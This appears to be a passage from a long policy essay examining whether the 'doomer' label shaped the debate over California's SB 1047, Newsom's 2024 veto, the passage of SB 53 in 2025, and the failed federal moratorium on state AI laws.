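The center did focus on the risk of extinction, and TIME mentioned its 2023 extinction statement in a profile of its founder, Dan Hendrycks. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed that statement, while their companies were spending billions of dollars on the research that Chau thought the center wanted to harm. OpenAI and Google later opposed SB 1047. Believing that AI might cause extinction therefore did not reliably show that someone wanted to stop it, or even that they supported this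 bill.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, mostly criticized the bill's design when he spoke to Goldman in July. He wanted laws against harmful uses, such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and thought SB 1047 wrongly regulated the underlying technology. "There are sensible proposals for AI regulations," he said, but this was not one of them. After the veto, he also blamed science-fiction stories about superintelligence for bad laws like this one.

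### Attacks on the money

Shortly before mid-July, someone posted a list of organizations with ties to effective altruism (EA) that supported SB 1047, including some funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to Goldman, Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." He didn't mention any clause of the bill or say what was wrong with the donors.

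That same month Pirate Wires made a more specific accusation, that Hendrycks could profit from a bill he had helped to shape. The Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools. SB 1047 would require companies to test and audit their largest models, and they might buy Gray Swan's tools to comply. Hendrycks replied that the required audits would check whether a company had followed its own plan, a job for accountants, and that Gray Swan did not intend to offer audits. Pirate Wires answered that accountants would still need test data, which Gray Swan's tools could supply.

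The accusation was fair while Hendrycks held a stake in Gray Swan. Gray Swan (2024) declared on July 25 that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to satisfy its audits. Fortune (2024) reported in November that Hendrycks had announced he would divest and remain as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, valued the equity Hendrycks gave up at about $20 million. The accusation also fits poorly with the idea that the bill's backers wanted AI stopped, because a company that sells safety tests for AI models needs developers to keep making models.

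After the August amendments, Chau wrote in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that "Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction were paying the salaries of the bill's co-sponsor. He conceded that the bill had improved, especially on criminal liability, but compared the change to "nuking silicon valley" twice instead of three times. He also called the abolition of the Frontier Model Division a deception because a board with a similar name survived. Calvin's own summary partly supports him, since it shows that the division's three main powers had moved to another agency, but the board had also existed in the earlier version.

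### Attacks through other groups' proposals

The policy writer Dean Ball came closest to tying SB 1047 to actual demands for a ban. In an August 2024 article for Pirate Wires, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he described a network of "doomers" who had reached lawmakers before other experts did. He listed several of their proposals, including the Center for AI Safety's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which Ball regarded as a de facto ban on open models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He also cited Gladstone AI's suggestion of criminal penalties and the startup Conjecture's plan to create an international consortium and outlaw all AI development outside it.

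Gladstone and Conjecture did not sponsor SB 1047. The center's political arm did, but the threshold in Wiener's bill was a thousand times higher than the center's. The bill did not forbid open release even above that threshold, so it was not the near-ban on open models that the center may have wanted.

Ball also linked Wiener himself to EA through housing grants. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball concluded that it was "not surprising" that the senator agreed with EA about AI. Grants to a housing group are weak evidence of influence over AI policy, particularly because Wiener had championed housing since at least 2018 and had his own reasons to welcome the group's support.

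The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most visible campaign. It used letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website, according to Wiener (2024) in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The claims he answered in this July 1 letter were about the bill's effects, such as prison for developers, an exodus of companies and the end of open-source AI. The firm's lawyers were politer than much of the campaign, telling Wiener in a formal letter of August 2 that they were confident he meant to protect Californians (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

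Chau's two posts and Ball's article associate SB 1047 with donors and with people who feared extinction. None of the three pieces mentions PauseAI, the pause letter or Yudkowsky's call for air strikes, although opponents could have used any of these. Only Ball's article mentions ban proposals, and most of the ones he chose were policy papers.

### Who wrote the bill?

Pirate Wires alleged that the Center for AI Safety's political arm wrote SB 1047 "in all but name", and Ball repeated the phrase. Calvin described the political arm's work on the bill as technical advice. He said on a podcast in May 2024 that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on everything in it. He also said that Wiener had approached the center, which then created the political arm, partly to answer such requests from policymakers. Wiener later asked the political arm to co-sponsor the bill. Hendrycks defended individual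 provisions online and testified for the bill on July 2.

The center was clearly important, but it was not the bill's only author. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Astral Codex Ten describes the nonprofit as a generic progressive group with no part in the AI safety movement. CalCompute would give more people the computing power to build AI, so it would be an odd part of a bill secretly meant to stop AI.

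### Could a regulator have turned it into a ban?

Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman that officials "could move the threshold up or down". The bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, and the agency could not change that threshold, which would only rise with inflation. Officials who wanted to regulate a $20 million model would have needed the legislature to change the law.

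Chau had objected to an earlier version of the bill, which had no cost requirement and also covered models that performed as well as the largest ones, so falling computing prices would have brought in more companies every year. Adding the cost requirement reversed that effect. If computing prices fell by three quarters, a training run that cost $120 million when the law took effect would cost $30 million, and the law would no longer cover it. But the largest developers' budgets were growing, so the number of covered models would probably have increased anyway.

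### Would it have ended open models?

Opponents had two reasons for expecting SB 1047 to end open-source AI. One was its kill switch requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August that this requirement would make open release impossible, because nobody can turn off a model that strangers have already downloaded.

Wiener replied repeatedly that the duty applied only to models in a developer's possession. Brookings found the text less clear than he suggested. A June 20 amendment limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer", but another line still referred to "a covered model" without that limit until the August amendments added it. Li's objection therefore had some basis when she made it, though earlier versions had plainly required control, and opponents had misdescribed those too.

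The other reason, liability, is much harder to dismiss. In a June letter on the R Street Institute's website, a coalition conceded that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but predicted that open AI near the frontier would gradually be phased out. Ball likewise expected a "gradual death". A company that releases a model openly loses control over what people do with it, and Brookings noted that determined users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

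Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model and posts it online. A stranger then spends $5,000 to remove its safeguards and uses it to make a weapon that kills thousands of people. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the original developer would still be responsible for the modified version because the stranger spent less than $10 million. To win a lawsuit, the attorney general would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care and that its model had made a material difference. A cautious company might still decide not to release its next model.

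Wiener pointed out that existing law already allowed victims to sue a negligent developer in such a case. The bill would have made those lawsuits easier to bring by giving the attorney general clear authority and by producing written plans and test results to use as evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that the debate over open and closed models was not simple or binary, and the bill's effects would likely have been mixed too. It would have discouraged the open release of very large models once they became dangerous, but it would have had little effect on smaller models and would not have stopped a company from training a large model and keeping it private.

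### What ban advocates said about it

Ban advocates who spoke about SB 1047 generally supported it, and none of the leading advocates among them presented it as the pause they wanted. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US asked people to tell their representatives to vote yes. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, also backed the bill. After the veto, its executive director wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (Aguirre, 2024) that the bill "simply aimed to hold the largest AI companies accountable".

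Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, described the bill as "a tough call" on August 26 but thought California should probably pass it. He explained his support by saying he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, and he compared AI to any other product that might endanger the public.

Yoshua Bengio had also signed the letter. In a reply to Li published on August 15, Bengio (2024) called the bill "a bare minimum" and a "light touch and measured first step". Opponents who feared that the bill would lead to stricter rules could reasonably quote "first step". Bengio wrote of a first step toward developing frontier AI safely, but the following year he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so it was fair to ask what he would want after SB 1047.

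Mowshowitz, who shares the ban advocates' fear of extinction, called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He thought the shutdown clause was too lenient on developers of open models, since it excused them from a safety duty that all other developers had to meet. He warned that nobody would be able to shut down a dangerous open model.

One would expect ban advocates to support SB 1047 whether it was a secret route to a ban or only a small improvement that fell far short of what they wanted, so their support doesn't show which it was.

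### How Wiener and his allies replied

Wiener answered the label directly on August 11, in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat who had criticized the bill. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" who worried about "science fiction" threats out of *The Terminator*. He set aside the merits of that debate and said such risks were "not the focus of this legislation". He pointed instead to engineered pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or banks, and cited former national security adviser Susan Rice and President Biden's executive order on AI. He also listed nine other California bills about deepfakes, discrimination and similar present harms, and noted that some of the same companies opposed those too.

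His description of the bill was mostly accurate, though opponents were right that fear of extinction had helped to inspire SB 1047. A critical harm could be far smaller than extinction, and most of the examples involved people misusing AI. But the bill also covered crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, and it required developers to report a model that acted on its own or whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) escaped. People who fear losing control of AI worry about these events. After the veto, Astral Codex Ten, which sided with the bill's supporters, summarized the bill as a way to reduce the risk of "existential catastrophes".

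Other supporters stressed how little the bill demanded. In a letter reported by TIME, prominent academics, including the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, called it "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risks and noted that companies would assess those risks themselves. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Goldman that his group had focused on "super-reasonable issues" and had not expected such a large counter-offensive. Hendrycks thought venture capitalists would have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". That was too sweeping, since the August amendments won over some critics, though not the firms leading the campaign against it.

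Ball's view of the AI safety movement softened within weeks of the veto. In August he had called its influence on Sacramento toxic. After the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he urged the bill's supporters not to join forces with unions and other groups he considered hostile to technology. In the same passage, which Astral Codex Ten reprinted, he called the movement "pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation" and a long-term friend of technological progress. He wrote that it could become the "anti-AI" movement its opponents often accused it of being "if it wishes". By October he was proposing that the two sides work together on audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules, all of which had been parts of SB 1047.

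## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and why did SB 53 pass a year later?

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate then accepted the amended text. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, while Astral Codex Ten reports 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. California legislators can add or change votes after a roll call as long as the result stays the same, which may explain the difference. By either count, the Senate had more than the 27 votes needed to override a veto, but the Assembly was five or six short of the 54 it needed.

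Senate votes against the bill had risen from one in May to nine. If the "doomer" label lost the bill any support there, it was probably among the eight additional opponents. But OpenAI and several members of Congress had also come out against the bill that summer. It still passed comfortably, and only Governor Gavin Newsom's veto on September 29 stopped it.

The label doesn't seem to have changed the bill's text much either. Anthropic suggested several of the August amendments, including dropping the planned new agency and limiting lawsuits before any harm occurs, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that Government Technology republished as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Wiener exempted cheap fine-tuning to address startup investors' complaints. He also removed the perjury clause, which Garry Tan and others had used to claim that developers could go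 to jail. These complaints were all about particular clauses and didn't depend on who else supported the bill.

### Li, Lofgren and the congressional letter

In an August 6 Fortune op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, Fei-Fei Li (2024) called SB 1047 "well-meaning" and predicted that it would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, scare programmers away from open models, and leave university researchers with less to study. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and offered to help Wiener write a better law. She did not mention extinction, EA or anyone who wanted AI stopped.

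Other researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, disputed Li's reading of the bill. In his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus wrote that her description of developers' liability didn't match his understanding of what the bill required, and complained that she offered little as an alternative. But the congressional letter against the bill and Nancy Pelosi's statement both cited her op-ed prominently, and neither mentioned that she had founded a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz (Lovely, *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*). The startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Fortune's author note for the op-ed described her only as a computer scientist.

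The investment doesn't show that the firm shaped Li's opinion. Li was the opponents' most useful ally, a respected scientist who argued about the bill's clauses and about research, while investors and bloggers on the same side were writing about "doomers" and their donors.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the day after Li's op-ed appeared (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill. The bill, she said, would make companies follow federal guidance that did not exist yet, and there were no standard tests for whether a model could cause a "critical harm". She expected the bill to make companies stop releasing open models, and cited a federal report from the previous month that had advised against restricting them. She wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed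 toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses.

Lofgren did not use the word "doomer" or mention donors, EA or calls for a halt, and she told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions. Wiener brought up the label in his reply four days later. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) says he had spent months fighting the idea that he opposed AI, so he may have heard the same accusation in her phrase about existential risks.

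On August 15, before the full Assembly had voted on the bill, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto it. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They conceded it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), they repeated Lofgren's points about immature science and hypothetical risks and warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". None of the passages that Roll Call or the Chronicle quoted is about ban advocates or EA.

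Wiener published his largest amendments the same day. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the changes had improved the bill but that he should still not let it pass. Besides repeating that the science was immature, they argued the following:

- Federal controls on the physical materials for biological and chemical weapons would protect the public better than controls on AI models.
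- A developer in another state could release an open model that Californians would then download anyway.
- If only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might gain influence over the regulators and use it against smaller rivals.
- Congress, which also had to consider competition with China, should decide the matter for the whole country.

The worry about large companies resembles Andreessen's story of the Bootleggers, but Lofgren and Eshoo presented the problem as a possible side effect and accused nobody of planning it. Their footnotes cite academic critics of AI hype, such as the linguist Emily Bender, who had testified to the House science committee in 2023. Bender shares the venture capitalists' view that fears of superintelligence are overblown but disagrees with them about nearly everything else in AI policy.

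### Hypothetical risks and guilt by association

Lofgren's objection that the risks were hypothetical would have been the same if nobody had ever asked for a pause. It resembles calling the people who fear those risks doomers, because both imply that the danger is imaginary. But it would have been guilt by association only if she had argued that the bill must be bad because some of its supporters wanted a pause.

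The objection is open to criticism because SB 1047 also covered disasters far short of extinction, and its required tests were meant to find out whether the dangers were real. Lofgren would presumably reply that companies can't run useful tests before someone has designed them. This is a serious disagreement about when to regulate, and it has little to do with PauseAI.

The label could still have had an indirect effect. A member of Congress who had heard for a year that fear of AI was a cult might have been quicker to regard a catastrophe as hypothetical. The letters contain no sign of this, and Lofgren's preference for rules on discrimination and deepfakes suggests otherwise. Andreessen had also called people who worried about misinformation and job losses doomers, so Lofgren was asking for action on risks that he dismissed too.

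### Pelosi

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, joined the opposition after the letter to Newsom, also for reasons unrelated to a ban. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*). She said Li was widely regarded as California's leading AI academic. On KQED radio, she said that California was the birthplace of AI and had a responsibility to get such a law right.

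Many people suspected that Pelosi had another motive, because Wiener hoped to win her seat in Congress when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections" and that people who suggested otherwise didn't know what they were talking about. Her motive is hard to establish, but her intervention mattered because she was close to Newsom. She praised him less than an hour after the veto.

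### What Newsom said

Newsom was fairly noncommittal until late September. At a Salesforce conference, he said he had watched two leaders in AI argue backstage over whether he should sign. He said he felt responsible for addressing "some of those more extreme concerns that I think many of us have", and he included the technology's strongest promoters among those who had them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He probably would not have counted himself among the worried if he had accepted the label.

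Newsom talked much more about California's position in the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, the same distinction Lofgren had drawn. He preferred "more surgical" bills. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that he was also considering the bill's effect on open-source developers.

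In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous. He objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He also thought that regulation should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that SB 1047 was not.

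In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wrote that California had to adopt safety protocols and might have to do so without Congress, and explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The message does not mention extinction, EA, donors or calls to stop AI. A California State Assembly committee later read it the same way, writing that Newsom had acknowledged the risks and stressed the difficulty of regulating before the evidence was in.

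Marc Andreessen interpreted the veto very differently. According to Roll Call, he thanked Newsom on X for choosing growth and "freedom to compute, over safetyism, doomerism, and decline", though Newsom had not described his decision that way.

Newsom's public reasons may not have been his real ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone had rejected the bill because it spared small models, since its opponents had spent months demanding that. He considered a more charitable reading, that Newsom wanted to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. But he argued that this would not help against terrorists, who could adapt an open model and would hardly comply with Californian rules. Newsom did draw a similar distinction when he praised other bills, so the charitable reading is plausible, but Alexander is right that regulating use is poorly suited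 to the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address.

### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom's fear of losing business is the explanation that best fits his record. California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure he used in both his veto message and a press release that day (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). The state's income tax revenue also rises and falls with the incomes of people in technology. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign any bill with so much organized local opposition, particularly from the technology industry, and called him "actually quite risk-averse".

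The fear may have been exaggerated. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, according to Astral Codex Ten. If investors had thought the law would cut the value of large AI companies by 9 percent, share prices should already have been about 3 percent lower, and should have recovered after the veto. Instead, the shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about half a percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is good evidence that the law would not have been a disaster for those companies. But this comparison could not have detected a loss of 1 percent, and it is little evidence about startups that aren't publicly traded. Newsom still had to respond to what companies said they would do.

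Those companies also had money and access. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall in 2021. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, though that sum also covered dozens of other policies. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, said that offending so many donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential campaign.

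The industry's dislike of liability is only part of the explanation, though Lovely's article in Jacobin treats it as the whole explanation and the industry's other arguments as cover. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, wanted AI regulation but feared that the bill would make anyone who released an open model responsible for what other people did with it. Researchers and members of Congress had similar concerns. Brookings found real ambiguity in the shutdown clause, although Wiener fixed it before the final vote.

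If drafting faults had been decisive, Newsom would probably have asked for changes. But Wiener said the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature, according to KQED. By contrast, Newsom said he had offered several amendments to a bill requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks before vetoing it the same weekend as SB 1047.

The truck bill is also a useful comparison because its main backer, the Teamsters union, was worried about jobs and road safety. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2023, so he was willing to reject a popular union's bill to protect a new technology even when no prominent ban advocate or EA donor was involved. But he did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed limits on addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of technology trade groups. He also signed 17 AI bills that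 year, mostly on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and labeling.

Letters from national Democrats probably made the veto easier, because they let Newsom oppose his own party's legislators with the support of other prominent Democrats, including Pelosi and the liberal Khanna. But he also had his own reasons to veto the bill. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

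None of these explanations depends on ban advocates, and neither do the main arguments in opponents' letters to officials. In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, opponents acknowledged that supporters had made amendments in good faith, but asked Newsom to veto the bill because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI emphasized federal regulation and the danger that companies would leave California. The harshest attacks on doomers appeared on social media, in newsletters and in magazines, where they could recruit startup founders to the campaign but were less likely to persuade a governor.

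The main reason for caution about this conclusion is Newsom's own remark that the decision on a bill like SB 1047 depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person had been. Nobody has published a record of those calls, and a donor may well have told him that the bill came from a doomer cult. That label certainly contributed to the public uproar that Newsom said had "created its own weather system", but nothing he said or wrote shows that the label influenced his decision.

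### What the polls asked

Voters were not the obstacle to SB 1047, although its support in polls depended on who wrote the question. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Its question described a new state agency that would determine how companies could develop AI models, potentially billions of dollars in fines for startups that disobeyed bureaucrats, and businesses leaving California. In late August the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found 70 percent support with a question that described safety tests, and liability for developers who failed to take appropriate precautions and whose models then caused catastrophic harm.

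Both descriptions were slanted. The Chamber's implied a power to direct research that the bill did not grant, and the fines it mentioned were far out of proportion for startups, most of which the bill didn't cover. The institute's description left out the costs. Astral Codex Ten reports that people from the two sides then agreed on a fair wording, and that Californians who were asked using that wording supported the bill by 62 percent to 25. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and technology workers were in favor. After the veto, Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, cited results like these in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024).

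The Chamber was free to use the most damaging description it could find in its question, and it wrote about bureaucrats, fines and lost jobs. It didn't mention EA, doomers or people who wanted AI stopped. Perhaps it thought voters had never heard of these people, or would agree with them.

### Two accounts of the defeat

Dean Ball had linked SB 1047 to other groups' proposals for bans, but he didn't mention those proposals when he explained the veto. In Hyperdimensional, he called the bill "sweeping" and thought it had tried to do too much at once. His example was a requirement that data centers identify large customers, an ambitious rule that had hardly featured in the public debate. He also noted how much regulation Newsom was still promising, and worried that the next law would require paperwork for every important use of AI.

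Alexander was skeptical of Ball's offer to work with the bill's supporters on narrower measures. He wrote that Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 considerably and that the large companies had ignored the concessions. He asked Ball to show that any group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. Alexander also thought the defeat had won people worried about extinction new allies on the left, who had previously suspected them of helping AI companies advertise their products. He wrote that "AI doomers" had shown they were willing to stand up to the companies by fighting them. He cited friendly articles in two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, as some evidence, though he admitted that Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, was an effective altruist himself.

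Alexander's post also includes a correction relevant to the earlier accusations about money. The $20 million in equity that Dan Hendrycks says he turned down was stock in Elon Musk's company xAI. His stake in Gray Swan was worth far less.

Both men expected another bill, but supporters doubted the expert group that Newsom had appointed to prepare for it. Li was one of the group's leaders. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said the choice made her skeptical that anything meaningful would result. Alexander compared Newsom's search for better regulation to O. J. Simpson's search for the real killer.

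### The expert report

They were too pessimistic. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report endorsed no particular bill, but it recommended public information about developers' safety practices, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

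The group also found that evidence had grown, even since its March draft, that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons. Evidence for concerns about losing control of AI had grown too. These were among the dangers Lofgren had called hypothetical the summer before. Li's name on the report made it hard to dismiss as the work of doomers, and the report gave Newsom the kind of evidence he had said was missing.

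Wiener used the report's recommendations to expand SB 53, which he had introduced in January 2025 with only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The expanded bill was built around the parts of SB 1047 that its critics had liked. Lofgren and Eshoo had said in August 2024 that they would support the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and had praised SB 1047's new public reporting requirements.

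### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The two bills compare as follows:

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
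| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No rule |
| Outside audit | Every year | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of computing, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
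| CalCompute | Included | Included |

For a developer that spent $200 million on computing, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 also dropped the rule about data centers' customers that Ball had criticized. The biggest change was that a developer could comply by being honest about its safety practices, even if they were poor. A company that published a weak plan and followed it could still face an ordinary negligence lawsuit, but the state would have little to charge it with under SB 53.

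Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53 that September. Several opponents of the earlier bill also softened. Meta and OpenAI made mildly favorable statements after Newsom signed SB 53, and Ball judged it much more kindly and praised its drafters' restraint. Ball had been partly right in his argument with Alexander, because a weaker bill could win over some opponents, but it had to be much weaker than Alexander had in mind.

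Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain his change of mind well. SB 53 still applied only to the very largest models, so it was just as likely to create a false sense of security about small ones. It didn't distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses either. The new expert report answered his request for evidence, but the most obvious difference between the bills was that SB 53 would cost the industry little. This supports the view that the burden on companies had mattered more in 2024 than the veto message's arguments about how to regulate AI.

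The comparison is also evidence that the "doomer" label did not play a large role. Wiener wrote both bills, Encode and Economic Security California's advocacy arm sponsored both, and both dealt with catastrophic risks. If association with doomers had been enough to defeat SB 1047, it should have seriously threatened SB 53 too. This argument is weaker because the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which opponents had attacked most, did not sponsor SB 53. A newer nonprofit called the Secure AI Project joined the sponsors. Wiener's allies may have learned to choose partners less exposed to attack. The attacks of 2024 may also have made them ask for less, although the clauses they removed match the complaints about liability, open models and bureaucracy much more closely than any complaint about the movement's beliefs.

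Ban advocates had become louder by then. On September 16, 2025, while SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book calling for a worldwide halt. Newsom signed the bill, a disclosure law, thirteen days later despite the book's publicity. The legislature had finished voting on September 13, so its votes don't show how legislators would have reacted to the book.

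## What part did the label play in the federal moves against state AI laws?

In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, including laws like SB 53, to President Trump's main budget bill. The Senate removed it in July, and the administration and its allies in Congress have since looked for other ways to override the states. Preemption threatens moderate regulation more than any governor's veto does, because a single act of Congress could cancel dozens of state laws.

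### The moratorium and its revisions

The House version would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (software that makes or shapes decisions such as who gets a loan). It exempted both laws that eased the use of AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology. A state could still have sued a company for using a chatbot to defraud customers, but it could not have made the chatbot's developer publish a safety plan. The bill set no national standard to replace the state rules. The House passed it on May 22, 215 to 214.

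Republicans chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate. But Senate rules require every provision in such a bill to concern federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on certain federal broadband funds. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

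On June 29, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a softer version of the moratorium that would last five years instead of ten and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption applied only if a law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have argued in court that almost any serious duty was such a burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

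### What the moratorium's backers argued

Supporters in Congress argued mainly against a patchwork of state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led much of his party's work on AI in the House, pointed to roughly a thousand AI bills before state legislatures. Cruz compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, which he thought had flourished because Washington regulated it lightly, and warned that heavy rules would help China. Supporters also argued that startups could least afford to follow fifty sets of rules.

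David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI who made the argument about doomers, co-hosts the podcast *All-In* with three other technology investors. In an episode released in late May 2025, while the moratorium was before the Senate, the hosts attacked Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and effective altruists as parts of one campaign for "global AI governance". They said the campaign wanted to pause AI development, had leftist funders, and planned an "Orwellian future" in which the government controlled AI. They also linked it to the Biden administration and to "woke" AI, citing Google's image generator, which had produced a Black George Washington.

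The accusation about a pause was wrong. Anthropic's business depends on training increasingly powerful models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued at length that the United States must stay ahead of China. Open Philanthropy had not called for a pause either, though it had once given money to the Future of Life Institute, which had. The hosts also conceded several times that AI could pose an existential risk, so their views were closer to those of the people they were attacking than their tone suggested.

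Sacks made a similar accusation on X after Barack Obama shared an article about Amodei's prediction that AI might soon eliminate many office jobs. Sacks told Republicans that this was "part of an influence operation" by billionaire effective altruists. He wrote that anyone who repeated such claims uncritically might be falling for a fake grassroots campaign by the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". Like Andreessen two years earlier, Sacks used the same label for people who feared losing their jobs as for people who feared extinction.

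Anthropic seems to have been the main target, since Semafor had just reported that Trump's circle was angry with the company for lobbying against the moratorium and hiring former Biden officials. Yet the podcast's hosts discussed the budget bill in the same episode without mentioning the moratorium. They discredited some of the moratorium's opponents but never explained why a state should not be allowed to require a safety plan.

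### Who defeated it

Sacks had addressed his warning to Republicans, and 52 of the 53 Republican senators, all but Thom Tillis of North Carolina, voted to remove the moratorium. That count overstates their opposition, because Cruz and others who had wanted the moratorium also voted to remove it once the deal with Blackburn collapsed. But Democrats and the independents allied with them held 47 seats, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it, and several, including Blackburn, Susan Collins of Maine and Josh Hawley of Missouri, had already turned against it.

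Blackburn withdrew from the compromise out of concern for children and musicians. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. Music is one of the largest industries in her state, Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers against AI imitations of their voices.

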